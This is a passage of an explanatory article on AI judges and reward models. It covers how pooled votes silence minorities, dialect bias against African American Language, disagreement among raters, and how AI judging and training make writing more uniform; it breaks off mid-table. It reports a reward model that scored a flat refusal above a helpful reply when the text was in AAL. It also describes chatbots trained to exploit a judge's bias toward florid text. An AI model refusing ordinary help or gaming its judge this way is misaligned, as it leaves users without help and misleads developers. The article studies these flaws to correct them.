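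A judge trained on votes like these will pick A every time and agree with a random customer 70% of the time, as in the earlier example. But the same three customers always lose. After 100 emails, each of them has missed out on 400 points, while each of the other seven has gained 100. If the disagreement were random, the losses would be spread over all ten.

This arithmetic assumes that one customer's point is worth as much as another's, which is debatable. A customer who reports a four-point preference may just tend to give higher numbers, and anyone who knows that the company adds up the points has a reason to exaggerate. Votes avoid the problem of customers using the scale differently because each person counts equally, but they don't measure how much anyone cares.

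### What a reward model learns from pooled votes

Developers usually train a reward model on many people's choices without telling it who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and proves that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks texts by their Borda count, a voting rule. A text's Borda count is the share of readers who prefer it to another text, averaged over all the other texts.

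With two texts, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with more it may not be. Suppose the company also collects votes on two clumsy drafts, C and D. The seven customers rank the drafts A, B, C, D, and the other three rank them B, C, D, A.

| Draft | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Preferred to D | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
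| B | 30% | | 100% | 100% | 0.77 |
| C | 30% | 0% | | 100% | 0.43 |
| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | | 0.10 |

B now comes first, although 70% of customers still prefer A to B. The three customers who prefer B put two drafts between it and A, and the Borda count uses that gap as a measure of how much they care. The measure is crude because the gap depends on which other drafts happen to be in the data. A reward model can therefore score the minority's choice higher, but the reason may have little to do with how strongly the minority feels.

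Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The paper also proves that no method can always determine from comparisons alone which text gives the most satisfaction on average. Pooled votes do give the right order when people's differences are random noise of the same kind for every text, but that condition doesn't hold for information that matters only to poorer students.

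These proofs assume that people always choose the text they prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people sometimes slip, and slip less often when they care more. The chance that someone chooses the text they prefer by *g* points is then

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*βg*</sup>)

where a higher *β* means fewer slips. Under this assumption the votes carry some information about strength of preference. The table applies the formula to the ten customers.

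| | The seven choose A | The three choose A | A's share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody slips | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| *β* = 1 | 73% | 2% | 52% |
| *β* = 0.5 | 62% | 12% | 47% |

If customers make mistakes often enough, B wins the vote, because the seven are nearly indifferent while the three clearly prefer B. Developers usually want careful raters, who would remove this accidental correction.

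Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with "distortion", the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a method achieves. Choosing A in the two-style example gives a distortion of 12/7, or about 1.7. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 4 points, *β* is 1 and each person supplies only one comparison, the paper's formula implies that every method has a distortion of at least 2.07 in its worst case. A distortion of 2.07 means losing about half of the available satisfaction.

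Standard training on a reward model can do much worse than this, especially when developers limit how far the new model may move from the old one, as they normally do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of texts that no other mix would beat in a vote, roughly achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, but that doesn't make it better in every case. With the four drafts above and no slips, Nash learning would choose A, which beats every other draft 70 to 30, while the standard method would choose B.

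### How judges handle split verdicts

Raters often disagree in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had rated each pair of chatbot responses. They called a pair split if the raters preferred different responses and at least one felt strongly. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

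| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to some splits between raters, but most came from differences that a reasonable person could judge either way. For example, one rater preferred a 53-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another preferred the 356-word answer.

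Reward models barely reflect these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the pooled HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters had agreed on the winner, 1.34 when raters had strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most raters had called a tie. A developer who read the gap as a measure of confidence would think that raters agreed nearly as much on the most divisive pairs as on the easy ones. Training on every individual verdict instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

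AI judges also consistently picked a winner when people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that this unfairly penalized some models, for example when a model responded to an unclear request by asking what the user meant.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is better known for its finding that different models write alike, but it also has much denser data on disagreement. The researchers collected 31,250 human judgments of responses to 50 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. People scored single responses in 18,750 of these judgments and chose between two responses in the other 12,500. Twenty-five people judged every item, so the researchers could see how opinion divided instead of guessing from three or four votes.

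The researchers compared the average human score with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, including GPT-4o. The models' scores correlated less with the human average for responses of similar quality and for responses that divided the raters, whether people had scored responses one at a time or in pairs. The researchers selected these groups in several ways and found the same pattern each time.

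Some of that drop would happen even with a perfect judge. Suppose one person's score typically strays from the average reader's by one point. The mean of 25 scores then has a typical error of 0.2. If true quality varies between responses by a standard deviation of *s*, a perfect judge's correlation with the human means is

*s* / √(*s*² + 0.2²)

This gives 0.93 when *s* is 0.5, but 0.71 when the responses are so alike that *s* is 0.2. More disagreement between raters also lowers the ceiling, because it makes the means less precise. The drop is therefore a reason to distrust close verdicts, but it doesn't prove that the judges got worse at reading the texts.

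Jiang and colleagues compared the judges only with mean ratings, so their results also can't show whose preferences the judges missed. A metaphor that every reader scores 3 has the same mean as one that half the readers score 1 and the other half 5. A judge that gives both metaphors a 3 would look perfectly calibrated, although no reader gave the second one a 3.

### Dialect

A judge that follows average preferences could easily overlook people who read and write a less common form of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 pairs of responses with known preferences, along with the requests, into AAL. The reward models picked the preferred response four percentage points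 less often in AAL than in mainstream American English. All 17 did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

In one example, a user asks where to have a sick dog put down. A reward model gave the higher score to a reply that offered emotional support and suggested talking to a vet when the replies were in mainstream English, but to a flat refusal to help when they were in African American Language (AAL).

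The models also gave lower scores to the AAL versions of the responses. Even when the request was in AAL, all 17 gave a higher score to a reply in mainstream English. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

The evidence from human writing is less clear. Mire and colleagues also used reward models to compare 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, with mainstream versions written by people. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the AAL version and two showed no clear preference. One likely reason for the difference is that the program's AAL isn't very natural. AAL-speaking students had rated similar translations 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalized awkward text as well as dialect. But the tweets are also an imperfect test, because they had no request attached and reward models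 don't usually score text without one.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) had ten reward models score the correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard American English and once with it in AAL. The answer stayed the same, so a fair model would give it the same score both times. Eight of the ten showed a significant gap, but its direction varied with the topic. On average, the scores favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and AAL for logic and planning, with no significant difference for mathematics. All these effects were small.

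The direction of the difference also changed with training. One 8-billion-parameter model from the research institute AI2 scored answers 0.41 points higher when the problem was in standard English. An instruction-tuned version of the same model, trained further to follow requests, scored those answers 0.19 points lower.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Mire and colleagues found a penalty for replies machine-translated into AAL, while Yang changed only the question. A shift in scores caused by the question's wording may do little harm when a judge compares two replies to the same question, since both scores can move together. It matters more when a developer compares scores across questions, for instance to select training examples.

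Together, these results mean a developer can't correct the bias by measuring one dialect penalty and adding it back to every score, because a correction that suits algorithm problems would make the bias worse on planning. The developer has to test the judge on the kind of text it will score. The same applies to judges that mark learners' essays.

Neither study asked AAL speakers which replies they preferred. Mire and colleagues assumed that the original preferences still held after translation, and they cite another study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. So matching the user's dialect is not a safe default, even for a developer who wants to serve AAL speakers better.

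### Taste or noise?

Ignoring the three customers in the opening example would do no harm if they had just been careless. But in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between professionals often reflects taste and should be kept in the data. Their benchmark covers landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos, but no prose, so their argument applies to writing only by analogy.

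Twenty-eight creative professionals from 13 countries made about 15,000 judgments of AI-generated work. They chose between pairs, explained their choices and scored each piece from 1 to 5 for following the request, usability and visual appeal. They agreed more about whether a piece followed the request than about whether it looked good. One evaluator found an advertising image "editorial and stylish" and another found it cheap.

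Agreement also depended on the stage of the work. The table gives Kendall's W, which is 1 when all evaluators rank the work identically. Five evaluators ranking at random would average a W of about 0.2.

| | First ideas | Mock-up | Final refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

By the final stage, evaluators of the advertising images were mostly checking things like typography, where faults are easy to point out. All the landing pages worked acceptably by then, so personal preference decided more of the verdicts on them. Drafts from strong language models are probably more like the landing pages, since few have faults that would decide a verdict.

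Hopkins and colleagues conclude that models should be reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't. That is sensible, but a low W can result from either differing tastes or careless judging. The evaluators' explanations are better evidence of which it is, and having the same people judge the work again a month later would be better still. The groups were small, and most of the researchers work for Contra, the company whose freelance network supplied the evaluators.

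Some evidence suggests that readers of fiction have stable tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from measurable features of the texts, then grouped readers by which features mattered most to them. One of the two resulting groups was mainly general readers and the other mainly critics and literary experts, with literature students spread across both. Disagreement caused only by carelessness would not produce groups that match readers' backgrounds. However, the readers came from five collections with different stories, so some of the split may reflect what they read.

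Fields often settle such disagreements with a prize, a vote or an editor's decision. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gathers 317 million preference judgments from 42 tasks, counting work as creative if its value depends on the verdict of a field's experts or voters. Such data could teach an AI judge what wins in each field, but a list of prizewinners would not show what the outvoted jurors preferred.

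### Predicting the whole split

One remedy is for the judge to predict what share of readers would prefer each option instead of naming a winner. For the company's emails, it would report 70% for A and 30% for B, and the company could decide what to do about the 30%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models of this kind, which give each text a range of scores instead of a single number. They trained them on data from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of texts for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but left out which standard applied to each pair. In one version, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness data, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness data. Training on both lowered this to 53%, so the model had detected that the raters were applying different standards.

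The researchers then ranked each text by the bottom of its range, which penalizes texts that some raters would score very low. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, one of the models had rated the harmful reply above a safe one 32% of the time. The cautious ranking cut this to 13% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness.

Caution is less obviously right for taste. Favouring texts that nobody strongly dislikes might protect the three customers, but it could also eliminate unusual texts that other readers love. The model would also need data on how strongly the three feel. A 70 to 30 vote looks the same whether they care a great deal or hardly at all, so the company would have to collect ratings of strength as well as choices.

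Models can predict disagreement to some extent, mostly after training for it:

- Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models were better than standard ones at telling split pairs from agreed ones. The gain was 0.16 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.
- *Leveraging Large Models to Evaluate Novel Content* (2025) tested models that can read images on the creativity of advertisements. They did very well at choosing between two advertisements, reasonably well at predicting the spread of human ratings, and less well at predicting where people would disagree.
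- Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, rewarded a model for stating a confidence close to the share of people who gave the majority's label. Its confidence came to match human disagreement better, and it labelled texts about as well as before. The tasks were detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, not judging prose.
- In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the study of persuasive arguments, the AI judge was more likely to choose an argument the more people preferred it, with a correlation of 0.49. Its choices therefore carried some information about the size of the majority, even without special training.

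The small models that Inoshita and colleagues tested on emotion labels did poorly without such training.

Even a model that perfectly forecasts how people split on every comparison can't show whether the same people are always in the minority. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that such distributional models can't follow one person from one comparison to the next. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that customers will split 70 to 30 on each of 100 emails, and the judge follows the majority. With the same forecasts, the 30% could be different people each time, so that everyone gets their way on about 70 emails, or the same people each time, who never get their way.

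### Juries of modelled readers

To preserve individual preferences, a developer can train a separate model of each reader and have the models vote as a jury. The individual models in *The Reader is the Metric* could be used this way. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also simulates each person's verdicts, using examples from that person.

A jury alone doesn't help the three customers. Ten accurate models of the ten customers would vote 7 to 3 for A, as the customers did. The outcome changes only if the company gives the second-language readers more seats or has the models give scores instead of votes. Giving those readers six of the ten seats would make the majority lose every time. Somebody has to choose the number of seats, but at least that choice is visible, whereas in pooled data each group's share depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

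A panel of general-purpose AI judges is not a substitute for a panel of different kinds of reader. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising inside chatbot responses, combined the votes of eight AI judges that had received no special training. The majority matched the human verdict (first response, second response or tie) about 48% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other. A single small judge that the researchers trained on human preferences did significantly better in both. The experiment did not test models of individual people, which might do better.

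### A judge for one reader

On paper, personalised judging does the most for the ten customers. If the company sends each customer their preferred style, total satisfaction is 19 points, compared with 12 if everyone gets B and 7 if everyone gets A. The company also doesn't have to outvote anyone or compare one person's points with another's.

It is hard to find out what each reader likes and to check that the judge uses that information. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. An AI judge scored how well the replies suited that user, giving them an average of 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary replies. The judge had apparently rewarded a personal manner, or just good writing, as if it showed knowledge of the user.

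To address this, they asked the judge narrower questions, such as how persuasive or how elaborate a reply is, and separately computed how well the reply matched the user's preferences. They also invented users whose preferences had no natural connection to their personalities, so a model couldn't score well by relying on stereotypes. Users who wrote enthusiastically might prefer persuasive replies in one run and the opposite in another. A model that ignored the user's history would win half the time on average.

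The best method trained a small classifier to predict a user's strongest style preference from their past messages, then told the chatbot to write that way. With Qwen-3.5-27B as the chatbot, the personalised reply beat the ordinary one for about 64% of users, excluding ties (1.79 wins for every loss). A method that looked up similar users raised the average score by less than a quarter as much, and a third method brought no significant improvement.

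That is real progress from a short message history, but it leaves many users worse off than the ordinary reply would. The users were also simulated, and most of the tests gave each one a single stylistic trait. Real people's tastes are more complicated, though their messages might also offer better clues than the arbitrary links in this test.

Spohn and colleagues studied preferences that users never state, but it would often be easier to ask users what they want. Length, format and technical level caused many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, and a user can specify all three in a sentence. The judge then has to check whether a reply is, for example, short and plain, which is a much more specific task than guessing what the user would enjoy. It is harder for a user to explain why one metaphor seems fresh and another forced, so a judge would need examples of the user's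 choices to apply preferences like these.

Personalisation also works only when each reader can have a separate text. A newspaper article or a hospital sign has one version for everyone, so someone still has to decide how much the minority's preference should count.

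## Do AI judges make writing more alike?

Suppose a thousand people ask chatbots for condolence notes, and most of the notes they send express hope that the dead person is in a better place. The chatbots may put that line in nearly every draft, leaving a judge little to choose from. Or the drafts may vary, and an AI judge may keep picking the ones with that line. People often confuse these two explanations, but the evidence that AI models write uniformly is much stronger than the evidence that AI judges make writing more uniform.

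### How alike is AI writing?

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes two early experiments on people who wrote with AI help. Padmakumar and He found in 2023 that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Both experiments concern AI help with writing, not AI judging. They also suggest why uniformity is hard to stop, since a writer who gets a better story has little reason to care that it resembles other people's.

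Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers. The new versions used a narrower range of words, but 20 experts who read a sample rated them clearer and more exciting overall. The narrower vocabulary is weaker evidence of uniformity, because a passage can repeat its own words without resembling other people's writing.

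The best-known figures on how similar AI models' responses are come from *Artificial Hivemind*, whose 25-rater annotations appeared in the previous section. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. A model's responses to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both were Qwen models from the same company.

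The comparison with unrelated requests makes these figures look more striking than they are. Two condolence notes will resemble each other more than a condolence note resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

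Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. The rest probably comes from models repeating the same ideas, because the stricter comparison leaves out pairs that share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label the metaphor for time in each of 2,150 responses from the original study. About 90% compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, "river" and "weaver", but only 3.3% of the responses mentioned weaving, and the rest used various rarer images. If anything, this correction makes the responses look more alike, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

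Neither study shows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand people asked for a metaphor for time might mostly do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers in a small pilot, but suspected AI had written most of the submissions and didn't use them.

### Where the variety is lost in training

The clearest evidence that models write with less variety than they could comes from comparing them with their own earlier versions. Developers first train a language model to predict text in a vast collection of writing, which produces a base model. They then turn it into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning.

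*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied responses from the open model family Olmo 3 were after each stage of post-training. It compared 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
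| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Imitation reduced variety the most in both versions. The Think version had learned from the written reasoning of two other AI models, while the Instruct version had learned from a wider range of sources. AI judges were involved mainly at the preference stage, where GPT models had chosen the better answer in some of the Instruct version's pairs. They therefore probably account for no more than 23 of the 66 points lost, and possibly much less, because other pairs came from elsewhere. The Think version lost only 4 points at this stage, but it had less variety left to lose.

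Imitation can give a model very specific habits. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. But imitation doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be more varied than the human text they are meant to match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety. The choice of examples seems to matter more than the training method.

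Preference training also reduced variety in the earlier OLMo-2 family of models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage of their training.

An AI judge that compares one story with another can't detect that a model keeps writing nearly the same story. Among 16 short stories by the Olmo 3 base model, Karouzos and colleagues counted the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. The finished models could be expected to win easily, since a base model hasn't learned to follow requests.

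### How a judge could reduce variety

An AI judge can make writing more uniform even if the model that writes the drafts never changes. Suppose 20% of condolence drafts say the person is in a better place, and each user's chatbot writes five drafts and sends the one the judge scores highest. If the judge scores drafts with that line slightly higher and they are otherwise equal, the line will appear whenever at least one of the five drafts has it, which is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67% of notes. If users chose for themselves, and half liked the line while half disliked it, it would appear in about 34%. Applying the judge's preference to everyone therefore doubles how often the line appears, even though the preference may be harmless in any one note.

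Training on the judge's verdicts can have a larger effect, because it changes what the model writes in the first place. Zhang, Yu and colleagues worked out one way this could happen in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They start from the idea that people like familiar text, which they call "typicality bias". Write *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) for the probability that the starting model gives to a text *y*, and *q*(*y*) for the text's true quality. A reward with typicality bias is then

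*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *a* log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)

where *a* is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Developers usually train the new model to get a high average reward while penalizing it for moving away from the starting model. If the new model gives text *y* the probability *p*(*y*), training maximizes the average of

*r*(*y*) − *b* log(*p*(*y*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*))

over the texts it writes, where *b* is the strength of the penalty. The best solution is to multiply each starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/*b*</sup> and rescale so that the total is 1. Putting the biased reward into that solution gives

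*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)<sup>1 + *a*/*b*</sup> × *e*<sup>*q*(*y*)/*b*</sup>

When *a* is positive, the exponent on the starting probability is greater than 1, so common texts become more common and rare texts become rarer. The table shows this effect for three equally good openings for a condolence note, using invented starting probabilities.

| Opening | Before training | After, if *a* = *b* | After, if *a* = 3*b* |
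| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I was so sorry to hear about your father. | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Your news reached me this morning. | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Please don't feel you have to answer this. | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |

If *a* is zero, the three openings keep their original shares. A judge with no preference for familiar text would therefore preserve the existing variety among equally good texts. It could still reduce variety if it gave high scores to only a narrow range of writing, because the last term in the formula favours the highest-scoring text, and more strongly when *b* is small.

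### How strong is the preference for familiar text?

To estimate *a*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful. The researchers estimated *a* at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another. A response that was more predictable by one standard deviation had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

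These numbers can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a 200-token response, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to an *a* of 0.57/200, or about 0.003. If *b* is 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 were used directly. Log-probabilities of whole texts can differ a great deal, so an exponent of 1.03 may still have some effect, but far less than the near-total concentration in the last column of the table.

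The pairs also matched only on correctness. The more predictable response may have been clearer or better organized, which would give raters good reason to prefer it.

The figures of 0.57 and 0.65 describe human taste, so replacing people with AI judges would make uniformity worse only if the judges had a stronger preference for familiar text or applied it more consistently. In a rough comparison in *Verbalized Sampling*, five base models gave a higher probability to the winning response in about 58% to 60% of pairs labelled by GPT-4 and about 56% to 61% of pairs rated by people. GPT-4 therefore seems to have favoured predictable text about as much as people did, though the pairs came from different collections and the comparison didn't control for quality.

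The August 2026 study of creativity by Tutone and colleagues gives more cause for concern. Their AI judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave stories lower scores on all eleven qualities, including surprise, when they were harder for it to predict. The relationship was weak for surprise but moderate for originality and novelty, where one might have hoped that less predictable stories would score higher. People also favored predictable stories, but only weakly. Part of the judge's preference may reflect its near-perfect marks for AI stories, which tend to be predictable.

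### Does training change a judge's taste?

The training that makes a model write predictably might also teach it to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Models trained on its judgments would then become even more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) by following two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training.

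At every stage, each model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable the stories were to the other family's base model. Each model also had to choose the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other family, so self-preference could not affect the result.

In the table, the story columns show how much less surprising each word or part of a word became. The judging columns show by how many percentage points the judge favored the more predictable story in an average pair, calculated from the published estimates. A negative number there means the judge favored the less predictable story.

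| After this stage | OLMo-2 stories | OLMo-2 judging | Zephyr stories | Zephyr judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | | 2.3 | | −0.8 |
| Imitation | 9.2% | 1.9 | 24.9% | −0.8 |
| Preferences | 7.0% | 2.6 | 24.0% | −2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 2.8 | | |

The stories became 7% to 25% more predictable, and nearly all of the change happened at the imitation stage. The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed. OLMo-2's grew by half a point overall, and Zephyr's shrank. These estimates are uncertain, but the researchers put the largest plausible increase at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

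This result is encouraging for delegation, but it covers only ten prompts and two families of small, 7-billion-parameter models. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so the judges could have been responding to other differences between early and late stories. The experiment tested whether training changes a judge's preferences, which leaves open whether those preferences were right to begin with. OLMo-2 already leaned slightly toward predictable stories before it was trained as an assistant.

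Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried but failed to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. When they made the model choose words more randomly, its stories became less predictable but also less coherent. In one story, a river on a map has not existed for centuries, but a paragraph later someone has erased it. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and they preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that prefers predictable text may therefore just be avoiding incoherent stories, and the same could be true of the human raters behind the estimate of *a*.

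Training did damage the judges in other ways. When asked which story was "more creative" instead of "better", the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who wants to encourage original writing can't assume that asking a small judge to pick the more creative story will work.

### When uniformity matters

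Some uniformity is often harmless and sometimes desirable. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types by which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. Everyone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer. Answers to a maths problem should reach the same result but can use different methods. An account of why Isaac Newton is famous can vary in emphasis but not in its facts. Stories should differ in things like plot, setting and tone, and advice on a Mother's Day present should offer different points of view.

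It also matters whether the same person reads the similar texts. The bereaved colleague might receive fifteen condolence notes in a week, and the line about a better place would mean less each time. If the notes went to fifteen different people, none of them would notice the repetition. A novelist who asks for ten plot ideas needs them to differ, while someone who wants a polite email to a landlord needs only one that works. Uniformity can do harm even when nobody sees the repetition, for instance if a school's pupils all learn to write in the style that an AI judge prefers.

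AI judges may be fairly good at measuring meaningful variety. Jain and colleagues had 11 people decide whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. AI judges that were told which differences count for each type of request had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority's answers, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. On creative writing, two of the three judges did worse than embeddings, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.74 against 0.79. The creative writing figures are rough because each type of request had only 15 pairs.

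### Rewarding variety alongside quality

The easiest remedy is to change the request. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking a model for several responses along with the probability of each, and reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as asking for one response at a time. On poems, variety rose from 11.4% to 21.9% on average, while an AI judge's quality scores hardly changed. But asking for several poems at once without probabilities raised variety to 18.3%, about two-thirds of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities worked no better overall than asking for all the answers together.

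Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 15 models and twelve topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings became much more varied. An AI model also sorted the responses by idea, and among those it could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

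Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. Their experiment supports only a narrower claim, because they tested just one such change, stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. Rewording seems to recover some variety, but a developer who wants variety by default may still need to change the training.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several ways to keep a model's responses varied. One method keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data, another gives unusual answers more weight, and a third rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

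Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward a model for variety across a group of stories written for the same prompt. Each story first gets a quality score for following the prompt, being complete and containing no comments about itself. If the score is below a threshold, the story gets only that score as its reward. Above the threshold, it also earns a bonus for differing from the others in genre, style, tone and names. A name earns full marks if it appears only once in the group and nothing if it appears in every story. The threshold prevents the model from earning the bonus with varied but nonsensical stories.

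Variety rose by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, and the researchers report that quality held up. An AI judge sorted the stories by genre, style and tone. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. This use of an AI judge is encouraging because deciding whether a story is humorous or sombre is much easier than deciding whether it is good. But the quality score used in training checks the prose only for serious flaws, such as incoherence. The bonus also pushes each group toward equal numbers of stories in each genre, whether or not the prompt suits them all, and two stories can earn it while sharing a plot.

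Developers can apply the same idea to an ordinary AI judge without any training. They can set a minimum score and choose at random among the drafts that pass, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the condolence example, if all five drafts pass, the line about a better place would again appear in 20% of notes instead of 67%. Choosing at random discards any useful information in the judge's scores about small differences in quality, but this often loses little because many judges do little better than chance on closely matched creative writing.

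## What happens when a model is trained to please an AI judge?

An AI judge with a mild bias can rank texts well and still be a poor target for training. If a developer uses it to compare two chatbots with the same habits, the bias affects both and mostly cancels out. But a chatbot trained to raise the judge's scores learns to write whatever the judge overrates.

Suppose drafts vary in quality and in floridness, and the two are unrelated. Both follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average draft, and the judge computes

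score = quality + ½ × floridness

The correlation between score and quality is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The judge therefore picks the better of two random drafts about 85% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.89)/π). Few of the judges in earlier sections were that accurate.

Now the developer generates 16 drafts for every request and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 16 scores, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality rises by 0.89 × 1.77, or about 1.6 standard deviations, and floridness by 0.45 × 1.77, or about 0.8. A perfect judge would have raised quality by 1.77, so the bias reduces the gain by only about a tenth, and most users should be happy with the result. But no reader asked for more florid text, and the average response is now more florid than 79% of the original drafts.

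### When more training makes the texts worse

A rise of 0.8 in floridness may be harmless, but training can raise it much more than choosing among 16 drafts does. In the formula from the previous section, training multiplies the starting probability of each text by *e*<sup>score/*b*</sup>, where *b* is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this example, this raises average quality by 1/*b* and average floridness by half as much.

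Suppose also that readers don't mind floridness until it is two standard deviations above the original average, and that each standard deviation beyond that cancels out four standard deviations of quality. The table shows changes from the starting model.

| Penalty *b* | Judge's score | Quality | Floridness | Readers' satisfaction |
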